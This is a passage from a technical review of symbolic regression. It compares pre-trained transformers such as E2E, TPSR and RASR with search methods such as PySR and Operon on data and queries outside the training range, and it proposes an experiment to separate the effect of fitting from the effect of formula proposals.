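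The last row doesn't fit this account. The model recovers -x₀x₁ - x₁² + 2x₁, even though stretching all the variables equally changes the balance between its terms. It fails on x₂/(1 - x₁/x₀), which the same stretch only multiplies by a constant. Shifts could explain this failure, as could the very large values the fraction takes when x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal.

### Why E2E standardises its inputs and recovers nothing

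E2E recovered none of the SRBench formulas from inside or outside its training domain. Standardisation alone can't be the reason, because the standardised transformer of Voigt and colleagues recovered 23% of them. The length of the training formulas is a more important difference. Voigt and colleagues trained their transformer on short formulas with at most one constant. E2E's training generator replaces each variable x with ax + b and does the same to the result of each function, such as sine, so E2E learns to write formulas full of constants.

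Standardisation makes those constants harder to get rid of. Suppose a model given x² between 50 and 60 returns 8.33z² + 318z + 3,025, which is correct to three digits. Substituting z = (x - 55)/2.887 gives about

0.9996x² + 0.20x - 9.9

Between 50 and 60, this approximation is off by at most about 0.8, on values in the thousands. But its two extra terms mean it isn't equal to x², and at x = 3 it gives -0.3 instead of 9. Tuning the constants shrinks the extra terms, but they cancel completely only if every constant is exact.

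E2E's good fit near the data is also weak evidence that it has found the right structure, since a single E2E formula with re-tuned constants could fit many different two-variable physics problems. Voigt and colleagues ran the same test on problems with more variables. The table compares the refitted formulas with ordinary polynomials and gives the number of constants in brackets.

| Method | Two variables, 14 problems | Three variables, 33 problems | Four variables, 27 problems |
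|---|---|---|---|
| One E2E formula, refitted | 0.989 (12) | 0.736 (18) | 0.679 (12) |
| Linear | 0.855 (3) | 0.679 (4) | 0.656 (5) |
| Quadratic | 0.981 (6) | 0.882 (10) | 0.891 (15) |
| Cubic | 0.996 (10) | 0.929 (20) | 0.949 (35) |

Voigt and colleagues' description of E2E's formula as a universal approximator holds only for two variables, where even a flat plane reaches 0.855. With four variables, the refitted formula is barely better than a plane. E2E must therefore be adapting the structure of its formulas to some extent on harder problems, even if it doesn't find the right one.

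TPSR, a hybrid method, uses E2E to guide a search that favours shorter formulas. It recovers 35% of the SRBench formulas inside the domain but only 6% outside. Favouring shorter formulas thus restores recovery inside the domain, but E2E's standardisation doesn't preserve it outside. This is the main evidence against assuming that every design would share the other standardised model's flat recovery rate.

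### Rescaling the outputs

Naim and colleagues kept the inputs between -1 and 1 in their main experiments and increased only the coefficients, so standardising the inputs would not help. They instead tried dividing the example outputs in each prompt by a measure of their size, then multiplying the prediction by the same number.

On straight lines, rescaling the inputs improved predictions when the coefficients were far outside the training range but made them worse inside or near it. With coefficients between -1 and 1, the error rose from 0.000009 to 0.10, almost a quarter of the mean square of the outputs.

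The errors at larger scales should follow from that figure. A line with coefficients between -10 and 10 is ten times a line with coefficients between -1 and 1, and dividing by the size of the outputs makes the two prompts identical. Once scaled back, the predictions differ by a factor of ten and the squared errors by a factor of 100. The second row below uses this rule, so every value after the first is calculated, not measured.

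| Mean squared error | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 4 | σ = 5 | σ = 7 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.95 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| Rescaled outputs (calculated) | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 10 |

The calculation puts the crossover between σ = 3 and σ = 4, which agrees with the reported pattern. It also implies an NMSE of about 0.23 for the model at every σ. Naim and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar output sizes contribute to the failure but can't be the only cause of the cliff. But when error is measured relative to output size, exact rescaling leaves no cliff, and the predictions are equally mediocre at every scale. Similarly, standardising inputs made the recovery rate in symbolic regression steadier but lowered it somewhat inside the domain.

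The loss of accuracy near the centre is still unexplained. Dividing the outputs by a known number and multiplying back loses no information and wouldn't change a least-squares fit. The rescaled lines are no harder to fit in principle, so the error of 0.10 must come from how the transformer handles them.

### Models that respect shifts and scales by design

A prediction method is equivariant to shifts and scales if changing the units of the data changes only the units of its prediction. If such a method predicts ŷ for a query, it must predict cŷ + d after we replace every input x, including the query, with ax + b and every output y with cy + d, where a and c are positive.

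Least squares on polynomials is equivariant to changes of units, meaning that its predictions change units along with the data. The formula for a line through two points, y1 + (y2 - y1)(x - x1)/(x2 - x1), shows how this can arise, because it adds to y1 a difference in y multiplied by a ratio of differences in x. A network could be equivariant by design if every layer preserved these relationships. A simpler way is to standardise both the inputs and the outputs, run any model, and then undo the scaling. Changing the units does not change the standardised numbers, so the whole procedure is equivariant whichever model is used.

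For some families of functions, this makes full coverage possible. With evenly spread inputs and both sides standardised, every quadratic on every interval takes the form

αz² + βz - α, where 0.8α² + β² = 1

Standardizing the inputs and outputs to mean 0 and variance 1 turns every quadratic into α(z² − 1) + βz, where z is the rescaled input. The possible values of α and β form a single ellipse, which a finite training range can cover. For example, x² has α = 1.12 and β = 0 on [-5, 5], and α = 0.026 and β = 1.00 on [50, 60]. Straight lines all become z or -z. Sines don't reduce to a bounded family, because the frequency of a rescaled sine increases with the width of the original interval.

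RASR, the 2026 system of Otte and colleagues, comes close to this design but uses preprocessing instead of an equivariant network. It standardises the inputs and the target and rewrites each training formula to describe the standardised target. Its generator also places adjustable constants around almost every operator, so sin(t) becomes sin(c₀t + c₁). Otte and colleagues call these constants the main way one formula structure can produce functions with different shapes.

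RASR's published settings show that its training includes many of the shapes that a change of interval produces, though extreme ones are rare. For a sine of one variable, the typical frequency c₀ is about 1.6 and the phase c₁ has a standard deviation of 2. The sine on [50, 60] rescales to sin(2.89z - 1.55), which is an ordinary training example under these settings. For x² on [50, 60], the mean of x is 19 times its standard deviation, and about 2% of the squares in training would be shifted at least that far. The sine on [-100, 100] has a frequency of about 58 after rescaling, which fewer than one training sine in 6,000 would reach.

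The extra constants also have drawbacks. Otte and colleagues acknowledge that having one at nearly every operator gives the final fitting step too many parameters, and RASR's formulas average about 27 nodes on real data. They use R² to score results on known formulas, so those results don't show how often the extra constants cancel.

Standardisation is also sensitive to outliers. If 99 points lie between -5 and 5 and one lies at 1,000, the standard deviation is about 100, and the 99 ordinary points end up in a band only 0.1 wide.

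Rescaling helps even less when the query is far from the examples. If the examples lie between 50 and 60 and the query is x = 3, the standardised query is about -18, while the standardised examples lie between -1.7 and 1.7. A network that returns a number still has to extrapolate about ten times as far as its data extend. A model that returns a formula avoids this extrapolation but needs extremely precise constants. For x² on [50, 60], an error of 0.001 in α has no noticeable effect near the examples but shifts the prediction at x = 3 by about 100, when the correct value is 9.

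## Does search succeed because it adapts or because it has the right formulas?

A symbolic regression search differs from a pre-trained transformer in two ways. It adapts to each new problem by fitting and scoring candidate formulas on that problem's points. The formulas it can produce also usually include the true one, and if it returns that formula, it answers every query correctly. When a search beats a transformer outside the training interval, either difference could be the reason. Some methods have only one of these advantages, so they can help show what each contributes.

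### What fitting alone can do

Classical regression methods fit the data of each new problem, but many cannot return the true function. The table shows results for four of them on exact, evenly spaced points from y = x². One test moves the whole problem to an unfamiliar range, and the other moves only the query.

| Method | Can it return x²? | Points from 50 to 60, query 55 (correct: 3,025) | Points from -5 to 5, query 60 (correct: 3,600) |
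|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares with quadratics | Yes | 3,025 | 3,600 |
| Least squares with straight lines | No | 3,033 | 8 |
| Average of the nearest points | No | about 3,025 | about 25 |
| Kernel regression, bell-shaped kernel | No | about 3,025 | 0 |

All four methods handle the out-of-range context (even the straight line is off by less than 0.3%), but only the quadratic fit handles the out-of-range query.

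Kernel regression shows why most clearly. Its prediction at x is a weighted sum over the example inputs xᵢ,

f(x) = Σ αᵢ · exp(-(x - xᵢ)²/(2ℓ²))

where fitting determines the weights αᵢ, and ℓ sets the width of the bell. The formula depends only on the distances between inputs, so it makes no difference whether the problem lies around 0 or around 55. But with ℓ = 1, a query at 60 is 55 units from the nearest example at 5, and every term in the sum contains a factor of e^(-1,512) or smaller. The prediction is therefore zero for any practical purpose. With the polynomial kernel (1 + x·xᵢ)², the same procedure returns quadratics and predicts close to 3,600. Only the formula family has changed.

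A family of formulas can also be too large. Suppose the 100 points between -5 and 5 contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. Near the data, a quadratic fit is typically off by 0.17 and a cubic fit by 0.20. At x = 60, the quadratic is typically off by about 48 and the cubic by about 1,140, because any error in the x³ coefficient is multiplied by 216,000. The cubic family contains x², but the points are too noisy for the fit to put the x³ coefficient close enough to zero.

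Rocha and colleagues call the two requirements representability and observability. The method must be able to express the true function, and the data must distinguish it from the other functions the method can express. Their example is a sawtooth curve with fifty teeth. A ReLU network can represent the curve exactly, but a network trained on three of the teeth does not reproduce the other forty-seven.

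#### A guarantee that covers only nearby queries

Learning theory gives a similar picture of genetic programming, the evolutionary search behind PySR and Operon. Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, bound how much worse a formula can do on new points than on the m points used to fit it. Apart from a term for the confidence level, the gap is at most a constant multiple of

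R·G·√(s/m) + B·√(log|T|/m)

The first term accounts for fitting constants. Here s is the largest number of nodes allowed in a formula, R limits the size of the constants, and G measures how strongly they affect the predictions. The second term accounts for choosing a structure, where |T| is the number of allowed structures and B is the largest possible prediction.

This bound does not depend on the pre-training interval. It applies to points between 50 and 60 as well as to points between -5 and 5, although B and G are usually larger for larger inputs. However, the proof assumes that new points come from the same distribution as the fitted ones. The bound therefore supports fitting for out-of-range contexts but gives no assurance for out-of-range queries.

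### How much of PySR's accuracy comes from recovered formulas

The SRBench results of Voigt and colleagues show the same division. With data from inside the usual training domain, polynomial regression has an average R² of 0.28 on new points near the data and 0.13 on points from a different region. Its recovery rate is also 0.13, wherever the data come from. Polynomial regression can return only polynomials, so the formulas it recovers must be ones such as x₀x₁²/2, which least squares identifies equally well in any region.

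The two values of 0.13 match, which suggests that all of polynomial regression's accuracy away from the data comes from formulas it recovers. A recovered formula has an R² of 1 everywhere, so if a method recovers a share r of the formulas and has an average R² of A, its average on the formulas it missed is (A - r)/(1 - r). The last two columns of the table use this calculation. The published averages have only two decimals, so the results could be off by about 0.02.

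| Method | Recovery rate | R² near the data | R² away from the data | Missed formulas, near | Missed formulas, away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PySR | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Exhaustive search | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| DSR | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Operon | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Polynomial regression | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

PySR's average falls only from 0.65 to 0.61, and about three-quarters of the 0.61 comes from formulas it recovered. Near the data, Operon fits the formulas it misses slightly better than PySR does. But Operon recovers about half as many formulas, and its overall score falls by 0.13.

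PySR is less stable when the data come from outside the transformers' domain, with an R² of 0.79 near the data and 0.62 away from it. On the formulas it missed, this corresponds to a fall from 0.65 to about 0.37. A search that misses the right formula is therefore much like any other curve fitter, predicting well near its data points, wherever they are, and much less well elsewhere.

Polynomial regression's low score near the data understates what fitting can achieve. Its formulas average 269 operators, but each problem has only 255 points, which probably leaves many of the fits with too many constants. On the physics problems with two to four variables, ordinary cubic polynomials fitted far better.

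### Why genetic programming can extrapolate badly

Ramlan and Kronberger (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, describe genetic programming as "prone to unreliable behaviour in extrapolation", so PySR's results may not hold for genetic programming in general. Genetic programming selects formulas by how well they fit the available points, and many formulas can fit those points about equally well. One of them might divide by x - 7. If the data stop at x = 5, that formula can fit them well and still produce enormous values near x = 7.

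The proposed remedy estimates where the inputs are sparse and adds artificial data there. A "teacher" model, fitted to the original data, predicts outputs at new inputs in those regions, and a "student" model trains on the original and artificial points together. Neural networks, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and genetic programming each serve as both teacher and student on six benchmark datasets.

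Genetic programming often improves with the extra data, especially in extrapolation regions, but it is less clear which method is the best teacher. In an earlier version with the same title, Ramlan, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) found that genetic programming gained most with neural networks and random forests as teachers, and changed only slightly within the range of the data. The later version reports the most important gains when one form of genetic programming is the teacher for another.

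The teacher has no observations from the sparse regions either, so the artificial points cannot reveal the true function there. They more likely help by ruling out extreme formulas. A random forest, for example, predicts averages of its training outputs, so its predictions level off outside the data. A student kept near those predictions avoids the worst errors, but it may also miss a correct formula that keeps rising.

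Having the right formula in the family is also not enough if the search rarely finds it. PySR, Operon and gplearn can all combine ordinary arithmetic with standard functions, and all three score candidates on the new points. Voigt and colleagues found that their recovery rates inside the domain were 45%, 23% and 9%, respectively, and that their formulas averaged about 7, 21 and 35 operators. The programs differ in many other ways, but this pattern fits the cubic example, where an unnecessary term did little harm near the data but a great deal far from it.

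### Adding a tree search to a transformer

If search is robust because it adapts, adding adaptation to a pre-trained model should help outside the training domain. The best-tested example is TPSR, from *Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2023). It takes an existing transformer, usually E2E, and leaves its weights unchanged. It builds the formula using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores several continuations and spends more effort on those that lead to good results, instead of always writing the most probable next piece.

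Each round of the search has four steps:

1. **Selection.** The program starts from the partial formula s and follows the branch with the highest value of Q(s, a) + β·P(a|s)·√(ln N(s)/(1 + N(s′))). Here a is a possible next piece, Q is the best reward found so far after choosing it, and P is the transformer's probability for it. N counts visits, s′ is the formula after adding a, and β controls how much the search explores.
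2. **Expansion.** The program adds a new continuation, chosen from the transformer's most probable next pieces. By default, it considers only the top three.
3. **Evaluation.** The transformer completes the formula, an optimiser tunes its constants, and the program calculates a reward on the actual data.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program passes the reward back along the branch, and every earlier choice keeps the highest reward it has received.

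The reward for a formula with l pieces is

1/(1 + NMSE) + λ·e^(-l/L)

where L is the longest formula the model can write. The first part measures the fit to the new points, and the second favours short formulas. Shojaee and colleagues recommend λ = 0.1. If L were 200, shortening a formula from 100 pieces to 10 would then be worth as much as reducing its NMSE from about 0.036 to zero.

This feedback helps on standard benchmarks. The share of Feynman problems with an R² above 0.99 rose from 0.85 with ordinary sampling to 0.95. On the 14 Strogatz problems, it rose from 0.36 to 0.79. On the Feynman problems, TPSR also did better than E2E when both generated the same number of candidates, so the gain does not come only from trying more formulas.

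#### What happens outside the domain

Voigt and colleagues provide the more relevant test, because they also moved the data.

| Method | Recovery, data inside | Recovery, data outside | R² near the data, outside | R² away from the data, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| TPSR | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Exhaustive search | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Inside the domain, TPSR's tree search raises recovery from zero to the level of exhaustive search. Outside it, TPSR recovers about 9 of the 144 formulas, while exhaustive search recovers about 50. TPSR's formulas fit new points near the data no better than E2E's, and they fit points further away less well than E2E's.

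Even inside the domain, part of the improvement comes from the reward for shorter formulas rather than from adaptation. E2E already tunes its constants to each dataset, so tuning constants cannot explain the difference.

Voigt and colleagues blame the failure outside the domain on the transformer's guidance, and TPSR's design makes this plausible. The reward is computed from the new points and is reliable in any region, but the transformer determines which formulas are scored. The default search tries only the transformer's top three choices for each next piece, so it misses the right one if it ranks fourth. Suppose a formula has ten pieces, and each right piece independently has a 95% chance of being in the top three. The search can then reach the whole formula 60% of the time. If the chance per piece falls to 70%, this drops to 3%. The real chances are somewhat better because several different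 sequences can express the same function.

The formulas a method can write therefore matter less than the ones it proposes for a given dataset. E2E has the same vocabulary inside and outside its domain, but its list of likely formulas changes with the data. Exhaustive search tries the same list of small formulas every time, and its recovery rate doesn't change.

When the transformer supplies a good prior, TPSR can find formulas that are too long for exhaustive search. Voigt and colleagues classify formulas with up to four operators as easy, which is roughly the range that exhaustive search can solve. Inside its domain, TPSR recovers nearly 80% of the easy formulas and about 40% of those with five to eight operators.

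The amount of computation also matters. With enough rounds and no limit on the choices for the next piece, a tree search would eventually try every formula. The default is three rounds. Shojaee and colleagues found that, on the ordinary Feynman problems, adding rounds improved accuracy more than changing any other setting they tested. More computation might recover some of the accuracy lost outside the domain, but it would remove much of the speed advantage over a search without a transformer.

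In their own extrapolation test, Shojaee and colleagues kept the context at its usual scale and spread only the test inputs more widely, up to 16 times as far. Without the reward for short formulas, TPSR fit the original data best but predicted comparatively badly once the scale of the test inputs exceeded 8. A closer fit to the context can thus make distant predictions worse, as with the unnecessary cubic term.

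### More candidates without feedback

Beam search is a weaker addition. It ranks partial formulas by the transformer's probabilities, so the new points affect the choice only after the formulas are complete. Inside the training domain, keeping a second candidate more than doubled the recovery rate of Voigt and colleagues' own transformer, but further candidates added little.

Increasing the number of candidates from two to 16 still raised the average R² from 0.76 to 0.91. By the same calculation as before, the R² on missed formulas rose from about 0.56 to 0.82. Beyond two candidates, the wider beam mostly found wrong formulas that fit better.

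### Refining a code for each dataset

A more recent design uses the network for more of the search. Chu, Vishwanath and Ganesh (2026), in *Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement*, train an encoder that turns a formula and a set of points into a latent code, a list of 512 numbers. One decoder turns the code back into a formula, and another predicts the function's values directly from the code. The second decoder helps give similar codes to formulas with similar values, even if they are written differently.

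For a new dataset D, the first code comes from the points alone. The method then repeats the update

zₜ₊₁ = f(êₜ, D)

where êₜ is a formula decoded from the current code zₜ, and f is the encoder. Training prepares the encoder for this by giving it corrupted formulas together with the right data and teaching it to restore the originals. At test time, the method decodes 32 initial formulas, tunes their constants, and keeps the 16 with the best balance of fit and simplicity. It draws parents from this pool, encodes them again with the data, decodes new formulas, and keeps those that score well. It also periodically adjusts the code by gradient descent to improve the predicted values.

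Chu and colleagues compare three ways of using the same trained network on the 14 Strogatz problems with 10% noise. All three use the same scoring rule and decode the same number of formulas. CMA-ES is a general-purpose evolutionary optimiser that changes the code using only each result's score.

| Procedure | R² | Formula size (nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Decode from the first code only | 0.795 | 13.0 |
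| Search over codes with CMA-ES | 0.848 | 13.8 |
| Repeated encoding plus gradient descent | 0.880 | 8.3 |

The comparison uses the same network and vocabulary throughout, so the gain of 0.085 is good evidence that searching on each dataset helps. The first two rows are averages of three trials, and the last is an average of ten. The spread between trials is about 0.01 to 0.02, so the total gain is clear, but the difference between the two searches is less certain.

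However, the comparison contains no out-of-range test. The network trained on inputs between -10 and 10, and Chu and colleagues evaluate it on random splits of each dataset, with 75% for fitting and 25% for testing. The test queries therefore cover about the same range as the context, as in the evaluation of RASR. Chu and colleagues call the 63 real-world datasets in SRBench out of distribution, and the method scores 0.559 there, compared with 0.361 for E2E and 0.794 for Operon. These datasets are unfamiliar in that they have no known formula, but the results do not show what happens when inputs fall outside the training interval or when a query falls outside the range of the context.

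The method could fail outside the interval for the same reason as TPSR. Its score comes from the data, but its proposals still come from an encoder and decoder trained on one range. It also periodically decodes new candidates from the points alone, which adds variety but relies on the same network.

### Building a formula one variable at a time

Morales and Sheppard (2025), in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, use the transformer only to propose formulas in one variable. Their system, SeTGAP, fits an ordinary regression model, such as a neural network, to the data. It then varies one input at a time in that model while holding the others fixed, and a pre-trained transformer proposes a formula for each resulting curve, with placeholders for the constants. For 5·log(x₁)·(sin(x₂²) + 1) - 4, the right proposals are c₁·log(x₁) + c₂ and c₃·sin(x₂²) + c₄.

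An evolutionary procedure merges these pieces and fits the constants. It keeps each candidate's structure fixed, so fitting cannot repair a set of proposals that are all wrong. Morales and Sheppard report extrapolation errors lower than or comparable to those of six competing methods, and say that SeTGAP consistently found the right structure. Those errors measure how well the finished formula predicts at query points outside the range of its data, but not whether the transformer would still propose the right pieces for curves from an unfamiliar interval.

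### Language models as proposers

A general language model can also propose formulas, run them on the data and use the errors to revise them. Voigt and colleagues cite several systems that use language models for symbolic regression, including LLM-SR from 2024, but test none of them. Their results for TPSR therefore don't show how well this approach works.

A language model may give a different result because it learns about formulas from more than points in a fixed numerical interval, and it can use a written description of the problem. If the description mentions a pendulum, a sine or cosine is a sensible proposal whatever the range of the measurements. The model can also write code to plot or rescale the data before proposing another formula.

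Such a system would be hard to evaluate on the usual benchmarks because the Feynman formulas appear in textbooks. A model might recover one from the description or variable names without learning much from the points. A useful test would need unpublished formulas and, as with any other method, would have to move the context and the query separately.

### An experiment that would separate the two

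No comparison described here changes only one factor and also tests inputs outside the usual range. TPSR and exhaustive search differ in both the formulas they consider and their computing time. Chu and colleagues hold the network fixed but keep the inputs within the usual range.

A cleaner experiment would use one trained transformer and one fixed list of formulas, with the same computing time per problem for three procedures:

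- **Transformer only:** the transformer chooses a formula and its constants, using any spare time for a wider beam, and never checks the result against the points.
- **Transformer with fitting:** the transformer proposes formulas from the list, and the procedure fits and scores each one on the new points.
- **Fitting only:** the procedure fits and scores formulas drawn from the list at random.

Researchers would test each procedure on contexts from both inside and outside the training interval. For every context, some queries would lie among the example points and others far from them. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with the true formulas removed from the list.

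If the transformer fails on unfamiliar contexts mainly because it does not check its answers, adding a fitting step should restore most of its accuracy there. If its proposals are the problem, random proposals should be more accurate than the transformer's outside the training interval, even if they are much less accurate inside it. Removing the true formulas from the list should greatly reduce accuracy on queries far from the points. It should have little effect on nearby queries, provided the list still contains flexible alternatives.

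Part of this would be easy to run now. Chu and colleagues already have three procedures that share a network trained on inputs between -10 and 10, and they could test all three on the same problems with points from 50 to 60.
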